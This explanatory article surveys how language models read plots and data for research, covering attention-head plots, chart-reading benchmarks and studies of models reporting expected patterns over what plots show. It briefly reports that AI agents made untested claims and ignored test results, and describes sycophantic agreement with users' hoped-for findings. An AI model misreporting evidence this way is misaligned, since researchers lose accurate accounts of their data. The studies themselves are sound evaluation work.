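# Using language models to find patterns in plots and data: evidence, biases and checks

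## Handing the search for patterns to a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. Researchers first used these models mainly to help with writing and programming, but increasingly they also use them to find patterns in data. The data may be a table of survey answers, a chart of sensor readings, a set of chat transcripts, or measurements from inside another neural network. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, relies on measurements of this last kind.

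### 144 plots

Suppose a researcher wants to know how GPT-2 works. OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and researchers often study its smallest version because it is tiny by present standards. This version processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads, for a total of 144 heads.

An attention head is the part of the network that moves information from one place in the text to another. For each token, the head computes a score for that token and every token before it, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. A weight of 0.9 on an earlier token means that nearly everything the head brings to the current position comes from that token. When researchers say that a head "looks at" a word, they mean only that the head gives the word a high weight.

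For a passage of 50 tokens, the researcher plots each head's weights as a 50 by 50 grid. Each row is a token, each column is a token it might attend to, and a brighter cell means a larger weight. The cells above the main diagonal stay dark because GPT-2 cannot attend to later tokens. Researchers call a head that always attends to the previous token a previous-token head, and its grid has a bright line just below the diagonal. The researcher gives all 144 grids, one per head, to a language model and asks which heads attend to the previous token.

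A researcher could answer this question with a few lines of code that average the weights along that line and rank the heads. It is a good example because anyone can check the answer. But researchers rarely need help finding a pattern they can define in advance. The same plots also hold regularities that nobody has thought to measure, and there is no formula for answering the open question "what do these heads do?"

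### Why researchers delegate

The most obvious reason to hand the search to a language model is the volume of material. A person can get through 144 plots in an afternoon, but the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023, has 1,024 attention heads, and each behaves differently on different text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes human expertise as the bottleneck, because someone has to look for patterns across many experimental results, form a hypothesis, design a test and start again. A single analysis has typically taken several people a long time. The amount of text to read can be even larger. The AI company Anthropic used about 400,000 sessions for a report on how people use its programming tool, Claude Code. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than sixteen years of full-time work.

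A model describes a plot in seconds and for very little money, but the bills add up when people work this way all day. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of model time per day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. The research organization also used agents, which are language models that run code or other tools over many steps and decide what to do next. These agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, whereas before June their total had been below the human one.

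The figure measures running time, not how much research was done. A good part of those hours goes into writing code, and analyzing experiments is only one of the six phases of research that OpenAI distinguishes. People also still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The practice is newer outside the AI companies. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists from February and March of that year, in which 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code.

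### Reading, noticing, interpreting, concluding

Answering "Which heads look back at the previous word?" involves at least four tasks, and a language model can do well at one and badly at another.

Reading means correctly identifying what the data contains, such as where the bright line runs, how bright it is and which head the plot belongs to. The web article *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* compares a previous-token head with a head that looks two tokens back. On a 50-token grid, the two lines are one cell apart, or 2% of the plot's width. A model that misplaces the line by one cell will list the wrong head.

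Noticing means picking out what deserves mention. GPT-2's cleanest previous-token head is head 11 in layer 4 (the usual numbering starts from zero). The bright line in its attention plot has a gap where the same token occurs twice in a row. An answer that lists the head but omits the gap is accurate but misses a clue to how the head finds its target. If a bug in the researcher's plotting script saved one picture under twelve names, the duplicates would be an artifact, a visible oddity that comes from how someone recorded or processed the data. A careful assistant would mention it before answering anything. Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the answer points to them. Posit, which makes data analysis software, finds that even the most capable models still overlook surprising patterns in long, messy sessions.

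Interpreting means saying what the pattern represents. A model might correctly find the line for head 11 but wrongly explain that the head makes GPT-2 repeat the previous word. The head actually records at each position what came just before, and heads in later layers use that record to continue phrases that have already occurred. The plot isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, because it shows where a head attends but not what the network does with the result. The model therefore relies on its prior expectation, meaning what it would guess from names, labels and general knowledge without looking at the data. For GPT-2 that expectation may be quite good, because people have discussed its heads online for years, and a model might identify head 11 from memory without reading the plots.

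Tests by Posit support keeping reading and interpreting apart. Models described plots well when the column names were neutral, but the same models did worse when the names suggested one relationship and the data showed another. Difficulty reading plots therefore can't fully explain the worse results. The gap is considerably smaller in newer models.

To draw a conclusion from estimates, an analyst decides whether a claim holds and how widely, so two analysts with identical estimates can reach different conclusions. For example, attention head 11 in layer 4 gives the previous token about a hundred times as much weight as everything else combined, while head 3 in layer 3 gives it about twice as much. If a previous-token head is any head whose weight is on average highest one step back, nearly half of the 144 heads qualify. A language model that lists six previous-token heads, or sixty, has set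 a threshold even if its answer doesn't mention one.

Human experts make this kind of error too. An earlier study had labeled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M, another small language model, a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues tested the label on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the highest weight in only 42% of them. The original researchers had presumably read their plots correctly, but they generalized the pattern beyond the inputs they studied.

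The division matters because the remedies differ. A sharper image helps a model that misreads a diagonal, but not one that reads every diagonal correctly and then generalizes from a single passage.

### What the model receives

The researcher could hand over the 144 heads in several forms, and each makes some errors likelier.

Reading plots as images requires a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. Developers usually make one by training an ordinary language model further, as *Gaze Heads* (2026) explains, to take in image tokens, which are pieces of a picture in a form the network can process alongside words. In experiments with comic strips, *Gaze Heads* traced the link between the panel a model is describing and the words it produces to fewer than 9% of the model's attention heads. A plot shows the model the shape of the data at once, but a weight of 0.31 appears as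 a shade of blue, so the model has to estimate the number.

Giving the model raw numbers avoids the estimating, but they may not fit in its context window, which is the amount of material, counted in tokens, that it can take in at one time. The window also has to hold the instructions and the conversation so far. Without its dark half, a 50-token grid has 1,275 cells, so 144 heads produce 183,600 numbers. At three or four tokens per number, that is well over half a million tokens for one short passage. Some current models have room for this. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, the longest GPT-2 can handle, the count rises to about 75 million numbers, more than any model could take in.

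Code output is the usual compromise. A script computes the average weight on the previous token for each head, and the model receives 144 exact values. But a summary contains only what its author chose to compute. The average for head 11 in layer 4 would be high and wouldn't show the gap at repeated tokens. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes a system designed to combine the advantages of plots and exact values. The model views an interactive plot, zooms in on regions of it, and retrieves the exact values when it needs to support a claim.

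When something has no obvious plot, researchers can show the language model text examples instead. At every token, a network's internal state is a long list of numbers, 768 of them in the small GPT-2. A feature is a direction in this internal state, in effect a weighted combination of the numbers, that responds to some property of the input or promotes some output. One feature might be strong wherever the text discusses contracts. Single numbers tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for features. They train this second, simpler network to rebuild each internal state as a sum of a few features from a large set, with a penalty for using many at a time. This can produce tens of thousands of unnamed features. To name one, researchers commonly show a language model the passages where the feature is strongest and ask what they have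 in common.

### One question, or an agent

In the simplest setup, the researcher supplies all the material with the question, and the model answers once. Alternatively, the researcher can give an agent access to the network and let it decide what to measure.

Haklay and colleagues built both versions to analyze circuits. A circuit is a group of network components, such as attention heads, that together carry out a specific task. One well-studied circuit in GPT-2 completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit's components were already known, and the task was to describe what each one does. In the one-shot version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 received the results of standard measurements on ten sentences and described the component's role in a single pass.

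The agent version used the same model and also started from some ready-made results. It then wrote three to five hypotheses, requested experiments to distinguish them, studied the output, and repeated the process until it was ready to answer. This took an average of 4.5 rounds and about 14 requests per component. The agent could request the attention pattern on a sentence it had written. It could also request activation patching, in which the researcher's software replaces a component's output on one sentence with its output on another to see whether the network's answer changes. Unlike an attention plot, patching gives evidence about what a component does.

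For the 144 heads, the choice determines whether the researcher or the model controls what the model examines. If the researcher asks one question about a fixed set of plots, the model can't learn how a head behaves on text the researcher left out. An agent that notices the gap in head 11's line can write a sentence full of repeated words and check the head again. It can also draw 200 plots and describe only the most striking one, and a reader of the final answer may never learn about the other 199. The agent in *Beyond Pixels* has even more freedom. Its instructions are to find the data files in a folder, consider which questions are worth investigating, and keep analyzing until its time runs out.

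### Reported patterns and tested findings

Both ways of working end in a statement such as "head 11 in layer 4 looks back at the previous word". Until somebody has checked it, this is a reported pattern, meaning a regularity that a model claims to find in data. It may be true, or it may reflect the question more than the plots. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. It can be triggered by a suggestive prompt, a request whose wording hints at the hoped-for finding, such as "Layer 4 looks full of previous-word heads, can you confirm?" If the model agrees, the researcher may get their own guess back and mistake it for a second opinion.

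A tested finding has passed a check that it could have failed. The researcher first makes the claim specific, for example that the previous token gets the largest weight at nine out of ten positions, and then measures it on passages that weren't used to come up with it. The check often includes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. To get one for a head, the researcher can shuffle the weights within each row of its grid a thousand times and count how many shuffled grids put at least as much weight on the previous token as the real grid. If 20 do, the p-value is about 0.02.

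Many fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. At that threshold, testing 144 attention heads with no real preference for the previous token would still produce about seven "significant" results on average. A p-value therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many places were searched. A model's remark that a plot "shows a clear diagonal" includes neither a p-value nor that count.

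Researchers can, however, test the model that produced the remark. Its false-positive rate is how often it reports a pattern when none is there. To measure this, they need null data, such as the shuffled grids, which they know contain no real pattern of the kind they are looking for. If the model reports previous-token heads in 8 of 100 shuffled grids, its false-positive rate is 8%. Researchers can also plant a pattern by drawing a faint line into each shuffled grid, then count how often the model misses it. They need both measurements, because a model that answers "yes" to every plot will find every planted line.

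## How well models read a single plot

Researchers can test reading separately from the other tasks by giving a model plots with neutral labels and asking neutral questions. If the model still misreads a plot, its expectations and the user's hints are unlikely to be the cause.

### From pixels to tokens

Before a vision-language model processes a plot, software cuts the image into a grid of small squares called patches. A network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a long list of numbers that represents the patch and, after several layers, its surroundings. A connecting layer then converts each list into the format the language model uses for words. In many models, this produces one image token per patch.

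Companies publish their patch sizes, so readers can calculate how finely a model divides a given picture. At its default figure size and 300 dots per inch, the plotting library Matplotlib produces a scatterplot of 1,920 by 1,440 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels. The plot is therefore 69 patches wide and 52 high, counting partly filled patches at the edges, which makes 3,588 tokens at one per patch. Claude models from version 4.7 on accept up to 4,784 tokens per image. Earlier ones accept up to 1,568, so Anthropic's software first shrinks the plot to about 1,270 by 950 pixels.

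OpenAI's recent models divide images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 60 by 45 patches for this plot, or 2,700 in total. GPT-6 Astra accepts all 2,700 by default, but its "high" detail setting allows only 2,500, so the plot is shrunk slightly. Users of Google's Gemma 4 choose a budget of between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image, according to Google's *Vision understanding*. At 70 tokens, each token covers roughly 200 by 200 pixels of this plot.

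With Matplotlib's default margins, the plotting area covers about 2,100 of the 28-pixel patches. Fifty points spread evenly across it average one per 42 patches, while 10,000 average almost five per patch. If half of the 10,000 crowd into a tenth of the area, each patch there holds about 24. A default marker is roughly as wide as a patch, so those points merge into a solid blob that nobody could count. Shrinking the plot to the older limit more than doubles the number of points per patch.

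A patch's list of numbers can also record where in the patch a dot lies, so patch size isn't a hard limit on precision, but it gives a sense of scale. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 10 across the frame, one patch spans about 0.19 units. If the researcher in the example with 144 attention heads draws a 50 by 50 grid in the same frame, each cell is about 22 pixels wide, so the lines one and two steps below the diagonal often pass through the same patch.

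### A plot compared with the numbers behind it

*Does visualization help AI understand data?* (Li, Sun and Wattenberg, 2025) tested whether a plot helps a model that could be given the numbers instead. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were asked to identify patterns, trends and features of interest in synthetic datasets. The plots were plain scatterplots with unlabeled axes, so the models couldn't guess the patterns from variable names.

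In the first of three tasks, 120 points formed between two and five clusters, and the response had to give the right number. In the second, 20 points followed a parabola, with only three to nine of them past its turning point. The response had to use a word like "parabolic" or "quadratic"; "curved" wasn't enough. In the third, 50 points lay near a straight line except for one outlier, which the response had to identify.

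Each task had four levels of difficulty with 100 datasets each. Both models received every dataset in five forms:

- the numbers alone
- the numbers with a blank white image
- the numbers with a wrong plot, which showed a single cluster, a straight line, or the data without its outlier
- the numbers with the correct plot
- the correct plot alone

In these 12,000 trials, the models generally did best on all three tasks when they had the correct plot, and the advantage grew as the patterns became subtler. With four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as accurate with the correct plot as without it, and Claude was at least 1.7 times as accurate. Nearly all the errors were undercounts, and the plot also made them smaller. When Claude miscounted five clusters, it was off by at least two clusters 51% of the time with the numbers alone and 8% of the time with the plot.

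The blank image didn't help with the clusters, so the mere presence of an image doesn't explain the improvement. The models performed worst with the wrong plot, even though the same request contained the correct numbers. For parabolas, the wrong plot cut the number of successes by more than half, and words such as "curved" and "nonlinear" became up to eight times rarer. When the plot showed one cluster and the numbers contained up to five, both models tended to answer two. They pointed out the mismatch in only 7 of 800 such trials, so a researcher whose script plots an old file alongside new numbers can't count on the model to notice.

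Adding correct numbers to a correct plot didn't always help. At the second-hardest level of the parabola task, Claude succeeded 3.7 times as often with the plot alone as with the plot and numbers together. For outliers, the combination worked about as well as the plot alone or better, perhaps because the task depends on specific values. The input also changed what the models wrote. When they had only numbers, GPT-4.1 often copied out the whole table first, and both models spent more of their answers on means and ranges. They wrote short answers about the plot's main features when they had only the plot.

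Some of the failures are debatable. On the hardest parabolas, Claude described the correct plot as logarithmic, logistic or sigmoid in 91% of responses. Only three points lay past the turning point, so the curve barely came down, and a person might well have described it the same way. The experiment also tested only two models, which had no code tools and are now several generations old.

### Where the position of a point gets lost

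Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, examined the internal workings of three smaller open models to find where reading errors arise. Their test, FUGU, has 3,968 questions about simple scatterplots of 1 to 16 points, with each point having its own combination of shape and color. The models had to count the points, give the position of one, estimate the distance between two, find the highest or lowest, and average all the positions. All three models always counted correctly when there was one point and never did when there were 16.

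The models often listed the coordinates of the points and then calculated with them, so the researchers checked the lists. LLaMA-3.2 got 91% of the coordinates right in the simplest plots but only 20% in the fullest ones. When the researchers supplied the correct coordinates, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially, which suggests their arithmetic was mostly sound. The third model, InternVL3, already listed coordinates almost perfectly and gained little.

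Tartaglini and colleagues trained linear probes to test whether the vision encoders had missed the points. These probes are simple classifiers that try to recover a particular fact from a network's internal state. Probes on the vision encoders recovered the points' positions with 100% accuracy in all three models. Probes on the language models' layers did worse, most clearly in LLaVA-OneVision. So the encoders had recorded where the points were, but the information became harder to recover as it passed to the language model. A probe can recover information that the network never uses, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with supplied coordinates. Still, the two results together suggest that a sharper image would have helped these models little.

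The researchers then used plots of 16 to 128 points and asked about the points as a group: whether their correlation was above 0.5, which of two clusters a point belonged to, what kind of function fitted the data, and which point was the outlier. Supplying the correct coordinates made performance worse on every task. The list of coordinates contains everything the plot does, but the model has to work out the pattern from up to 128 pairs of numbers. The setup may exaggerate the effect. In Tartaglini and colleagues' example prompt, the template with the coordinates also includes an instruction to give only the answer, so the model can't write out its working. For outliers, the result also conflicts with that of Li and colleagues, who tested larger models.

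Training on up to 100,000 plot questions raised the three models' accuracy from 54–67% to 78–86%, but they still got 14–22% of the questions wrong.

By 2025, larger commercial models almost always answered the simplest questions correctly. GPT-5 counted the points correctly 99% of the time and located single points correctly 100% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as good. But on plots with more points, both misjudged whether the correlation was above 0.5 nearly 20% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

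### Counting is easier than locating

In *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)*, Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2025) tested ten OpenAI and Google models on 1,725 scatterplots. With a few worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 counted clusters correctly in 99% of plots with default styling, and Gemini 2.5 Flash counted outliers correctly in 90% of all plots. The models were much worse at locating clusters and outliers. No model found more than a quarter of the cluster centers, and the best result for outliers was 65%. Answers had to be within 10 pixels of the true location in an image about 600 pixels across, which is strict, but doubling the tolerance didn't change the conclusions.

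A correct count doesn't show that the model has found the right clusters. On average, a model's count matched the number of clusters it listed for only 61% of plots. When plots had no clusters, GPT-4o without examples correctly answered zero less than 1% of the time. The question "How many clusters are there?" may have encouraged it to report some. With worked examples, the best models answered zero every time.

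The plot's styling mattered less. Making the points more transparent raised the average accuracy of cluster counts from 67% to 69%. Very wide plots and randomly colored points lowered it to about 62%.

The plots that people find hard are a poor guide to which plots a model will misread. Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, compared eight older models with people on 851 questions from six tests. GPT-4V, the best of the models, trailed people most on stacked bars and on icon arrays, which show a proportion as a grid of small symbols. It did better than people on some stacked area charts, bubble charts and pie charts. Every model's pattern of errors differed reliably from people's.

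### Damaged and deceptive charts

Real charts are often screenshots or scans. In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions about complex charts, using both clean charts and versions damaged in ten ways. On the clean charts, the models scored 70%, 76% and 88%. Strong Gaussian blur lowered these scores to 45%, 54% and 54%. Heavy JPEG compression, the most common kind of damage in saved images, lowered GPT-4o's score by nine points, but Claude's by only one and Gemini's by three.

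The models flagged some blurred images but seldom flagged other damage. When the researchers greatly reduced the contrast, Gemini's score fell from 88% to 57%, and it flagged a problem with the image only once in 100 questions. Covering 7% of the chart, with patches over labels and other important parts, lowered each model's score by 10 to 12 points, and the models often answered without mentioning that anything was hidden.

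Some charts are sharp and accurate but have misleading designs. In *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) drew 800 pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data once in a conventional design and once in one of eight misleading designs. They asked ten models the same neutral question about both versions and collected more than 16,000 answers on a seven-point scale. If the design had no effect, the two answers should match.

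Inverting the vertical axis, so that rising values slope downward, significantly shifted the answers of all ten models. Distorting the chart's proportions affected nine, and starting a bar chart's axis above zero affected seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, with significant shifts on three of the eight designs. These tests detect whether answers moved on average, so a significant shift may still be small. The inverted-axis result also matters for charts that aren't meant to deceive, because ocean depths, rankings and the rows of an attention grid commonly run downward.

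### Newer models

Models have improved a lot since then. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash a redrawn version of a standard chart-reading test for people. The test has 53 questions on 12 types of chart, and each model answered every question 120 times with the options in varying order. Claude scored 80%, GPT-5.2 Pro 91% and Gemini 94%. Claude's score understates its accuracy, because it tended to discuss every option and the scoring script often marked such answers wrong. Even so, Claude did clearly better than people, or answered perfectly, on 40 of the 53 questions, and the other two models did so on 47. The human scores come from the original test, which used different charts, so the comparison is rough.

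The averages don't show that models failed almost completely on a few questions. The table gives the share of correct answers for selected questions in Seto and colleagues' results.

| Question | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line chart: read a value | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stacked bar chart: read one segment | 38% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Scatterplot: find the extreme value | 76% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
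| Scatterplot: read one point's value | 85% | 0% | 33% | 7% |
| Stacked area chart: find the extreme value | 97% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Shaded map: compare two regions | 92% | 96% | 1% | 100% |

Stacked bars, once among the worst charts for models, are now easy for GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini. Models still fail to read the value of one particular point in a scatterplot, which fits their earlier difficulties with locating things in a plot. Gemini scored 7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it usually settled on the same wrong answers, and asking it again wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

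High scores on familiar test charts may also overstate how well models read new ones. In *CHARTOGRAPHER*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt charts from three benchmarks as code, changed the data, and redrew each chart ten times, almost always keeping the same question. On ChartQA, which consists largely of conventional charts, GPT-5.4's score barely changed, from 93% to 92%. On ChartMuseum, a harder set, its score fell from 70% to 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 69% to 54%. GPT-5.4 scored 72% on charts redrawn with their original data, so redrawing didn't cause the drop. Models that had answered the original correctly did best on new versions where they could read the answer from printed text, and worse where they had to compare lengths, areas or shapes. Some wrong answers repeated the answer to the original chart, possibly because the models had memorized it.

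Resolution made little difference here. Halving the width and height of the redrawn charts lowered the average score of five OpenAI models from 53.5% to 51.1%.

Newer models are also poor at spotting misleading designs. Seto and colleagues asked their three models to list the misleading elements in 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones. All three performed inconsistently on the misleading charts. On the corrected ones, Claude reported 250 problems that weren't there, GPT-5.2 Pro reported 418, and Gemini reported 625, which is more than two per chart. The most common false alarm across the models was "small size", and whether a chart is too small is partly a matter of taste.

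Even these models are no longer the latest, but OpenAI's current guide, which covers GPT-6 Astra, still lists precise localization as a weakness, along with counting and telling solid lines from dashed or dotted ones. Anthropic likewise describes Claude's counts and coordinates as approximate.

### Image, numbers or both

The evidence favors giving the model the image for questions about the overall shape of the data, such as whether it forms clusters or follows a curve. Adding a long list of numbers helps little and can make the answer worse. The numbers are safer for finding the exact values of a few points, because even recent models can fail to read a single value from a scatterplot that they otherwise describe correctly. If the question needs both, as when the model should find an outlier and name it, sending the image and the numbers together is reasonable, though the evidence for that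 comes from two older models.

None of these experiments let the models run code on the data. An agent that can run code can look at the plot to decide what to calculate and then calculate it, which is better than reading a long table.

When the model receives both a plot and its numbers, the same script should produce them from the same file, since a mismatched plot can override correct numbers without warning. The researcher should also avoid inverted axes where possible, print important values as text, and distinguish lines by more than their dash pattern. Cropping a dense plot to the region of interest keeps detail that automatic shrinking would remove. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* documents a setting that rejects an oversized image with an error instead of shrinking it, so the researcher knows that any accepted plot reached the model at its original size.

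## When a plot contradicts what the model expects

Most columns in real data have names, and a name like "horsepower" leads a language model to expect certain patterns before it has seen any of the data. In expectation-driven misreporting, a model that can read the plot reports the pattern the plot's labels suggest instead of the one the plot shows. If the two patterns match, the answer is correct and nobody notices. The error only does damage when the data are surprising, which is when a researcher most needs an accurate description.

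Posit's *bluffbench* tests for this error, which the company's staff came across while building data-analysis assistants with language models. In each trial, the model receives a short request such as "plot mpg vs hp in mtcars and tell me what you see", with no hint about what the plot should show. It writes the plotting code, gets the picture back and describes it.

Posit tests models under three conditions. In the first, it secretly alters famous datasets that probably appeared many times in the models' training data. In the second, it invents data and gives the columns names that suggest a relationship the data don't have. In the third, the names are neutral, such as "x" and "y". A model that reads plots poorly should do badly in all three conditions, but one misled by its expectations should do badly only in the first two.

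### Horsepower and study hours

The mtcars dataset, which comes with the programming language R, describes 32 cars. More powerful cars travel fewer miles per gallon, and the correlation is −0.78 on a scale from −1 to 1. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, reversed this relationship before the model started by replacing each car's horsepower with the highest value in the dataset minus that car's value. The most powerful car, a Maserati with 335 horsepower, now had 0, and a Honda Civic with 52 had 283. Subtracting a variable from a constant flips the sign of its correlations without changing their size, so the correlation became +0.78 and the points rose from left to right as clearly as they had fallen before.

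Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported that miles per gallon fell as horsepower increased, which GPT-5 called a "clear negative association". None of the answers Couch and Altman quote mentions that one car appeared to have zero horsepower.

The study-hours plot belongs to the second condition. Posit's code draws weekly study hours for 75 students at random between 2 and 35. Each exam score is 62 plus random variation, but students who studied for 20 to 25 hours get another 28 points. The plot shows a flat band with a block of about eleven points far above it.

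All three models mentioned the block, and Gemini pointed out that the students in it did better than those who studied even more. Claude described them as outliers and added that more study time went with slightly better scores on average. That claim is hard to grade because a straight line fitted to data from this code would typically rise by about six points across the whole range, but only because the block sits a little to the right of the middle. Among the other students, extra hours make no difference. Someone who read only Claude's answer would come away with the usual belief that studying more raises scores, with a few exceptions.

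According to Posit's first results from November 2025, these three models correctly described at most about a tenth of the altered famous datasets. They scored 50–65% on the invented data when it had suggestive names and 67–85% when the names were neutral.

### Whether the models saw the pattern

The gap in accuracy between neutral and misleading plots is wider for newer models. A follow-up study, *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026), reports that GPT-5.2 got 100% of the neutral plots right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 85%. When the models received only the picture and didn't have to write code, they scored 97%, 100% and 87%, respectively. But none of them ever correctly described an altered plot of R's diamonds dataset in which larger diamonds cost less.

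Altman and Couch conclude that vision isn't the problem. The neutral scores alone can't prove this, because the neutral plots show different data and may be easier, but a further experiment makes the case much stronger. They gave the altered plots to a second copy of the same model, with no access to the conversation, and told it to ignore the axis labels and describe only what was visible. Its descriptions were fairly accurate. The first copy then had to write the final answer only from the text of the description. For the diamonds, the description correctly gave a falling relationship, but the first copy still reported a rising one. It can't have misread a picture it wasn't using, so the fault must lie in how the model weighed the evidence against its prior expectations.

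Experiments with ordinary pictures also show that a model can have access to both the color in a picture and the color it remembers, and that the question can determine which one it reports. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry. For the same image, a model can answer "blue" when asked about the color in the picture and "red" when asked what color a strawberry usually is. The analysis keeps only the pictures for which the model gets both questions right, so it can't show how often models confuse the two colors.

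Models also have trouble weighing evidence that doesn't come from plots. The Science News article *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports on research in which AI agents made claims without testing them and ignored test results. In a conference talk summary on pretalx's *Sara Altman* page, Altman suggests that this happens partly because developers optimize models to complete tasks, and slowing down when something seems off works against that goal.

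### Counting the legs of a five-legged puma

Altman and Couch compare their results to those in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), in which Vo, Dang and colleagues tested five models on altered versions of familiar pictures. They added a leg to 91 kinds of animal, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to game boards. They also removed or replaced single chess pieces. They asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

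All five models answered every question correctly on the unaltered pictures but averaged 17% on the altered ones. They counted legs correctly in 2% of cases, the rows and columns of game boards about as rarely, and chess pieces in 26%. Across all the tasks, 76% of the answers matched what a person would expect from the unaltered subject. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

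The perfect scores on the unaltered pictures show that a model can recognize a puma and give the usual number of legs, but not that it can count legs in a photograph. Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about each subject, such as whether the five-legged puma was "an animal with 4 legs". The models were right only 25% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, so they were biased toward the familiar answer. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as the word "Adidas", lowered the counting scores by another two to six points.

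Vo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds, which help a model recognize the subject. The share of expected answers fell by 41 points, from 76% to 35%, but accuracy rose by only 21 points, to 38%, so many of the answers that no longer matched the expectation were still wrong. This suggests that the models relied on prior knowledge and also counted badly when they did use the image. Linear probes, described in the previous section, recovered the leg count from vision encoders with 95% accuracy, so the information was present at an early stage. But companies don't give outsiders access to the internals of the five models tested, so the probes must have been run on other models.

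In one task, the expectation came from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. A model could make the same mistake with an attention plot. The bright line for head 11 in GPT-2's layer 4 is regular except for a gap at repeated tokens, and a model could report an unbroken line even if it had never read anything about GPT-2.

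### Charts that contradict known facts

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*. They wrote 48 multiple-choice questions about charts that contradict well-known facts, such as one that shows Mars as larger than Jupiter. The options included the answer the chart supports and the true answer. They also tested each model on the same charts with neutral labels, to measure how well it reads them, and on the same questions without a chart, to measure what it already knows.

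Without a chart, the 15 models gave the true answer to between 58% and 89% of the questions. A model can therefore score highly on charts of real data largely from memory. The table shows how six of the models responded when given the charts. Where the last two columns don't add up to 100%, the model chose another wrong answer or declined to answer.

| Model | Neutral labels: correct reading | Real labels: followed the chart | Real labels: gave the true fact instead |
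|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 91% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 79% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 49% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73% | 38% | 51% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36% | 17% | 58% |

Restoring the real labels barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.5 lost a third of its correct readings and Qwen3-VL-32B lost almost half. The charts were otherwise the same, so poor vision can't explain those losses. It does explain part of Grok's result, because Grok misread most of the charts even with neutral labels.

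Model size doesn't explain which models follow a chart that contradicts the facts. Without a chart, three versions of Qwen3-VL scored almost the same on the facts, at about 63%. When the chart contradicted the facts, the smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, favored each about equally, while the two larger ones clearly favored the facts. In other model families, some of the largest models followed the chart most faithfully.

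Lee and colleagues gave the same charts to 30 people, who chose the answer the chart supports 61% of the time. The best models did so more often, but every person followed the chart more than the facts. Most of the people's errors came from misreading the chart. They may also have known fewer of the facts than the models, and so had less knowledge that could override the chart.

Two features of the test probably make the models look worse than they are in normal use. First, Lee and colleagues set the models to their lowest level of reasoning and asked for direct answers. On a standard chart-reading test, asking Grok 4.20 to describe the chart and explain its steps raised its score from 38% to 75%. Second, a question like "Which planet has the larger diameter?" could be about the chart or the solar system, so "Jupiter" is a true answer even if the chart shows otherwise. The requests in bluffbench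 are about what the model sees in the plot, so the answer the model expects is wrong there.

### Attempts to fix it

Couch and Altman found in 2025 that telling a model to look at the plot and set aside prior knowledge made little difference. Vo and colleagues got only marginal gains from asking models to double-check their answers or rely only on details in the image. Showing the models examples of five-legged pumas didn't help either, and some models' responses expressed doubt about the examples.

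Altman and Couch then tried more elaborate remedies on Claude Opus 4.5. In the most successful one, the model first wrote a memo to itself that described only the visual elements of the plot, as if it knew nothing about the subject and couldn't read the axis labels. It could then use any knowledge in its final answer. With the memo, it correctly described 92% of the invented datasets with suggestive names. The memo didn't improve accuracy on the famous datasets, where no remedy raised it above about 10%. This is probably because the model has stronger expectations about the famous datasets. It has a general idea of how studying relates to exam scores, but it was likely trained on many descriptions of the actual diamonds data.

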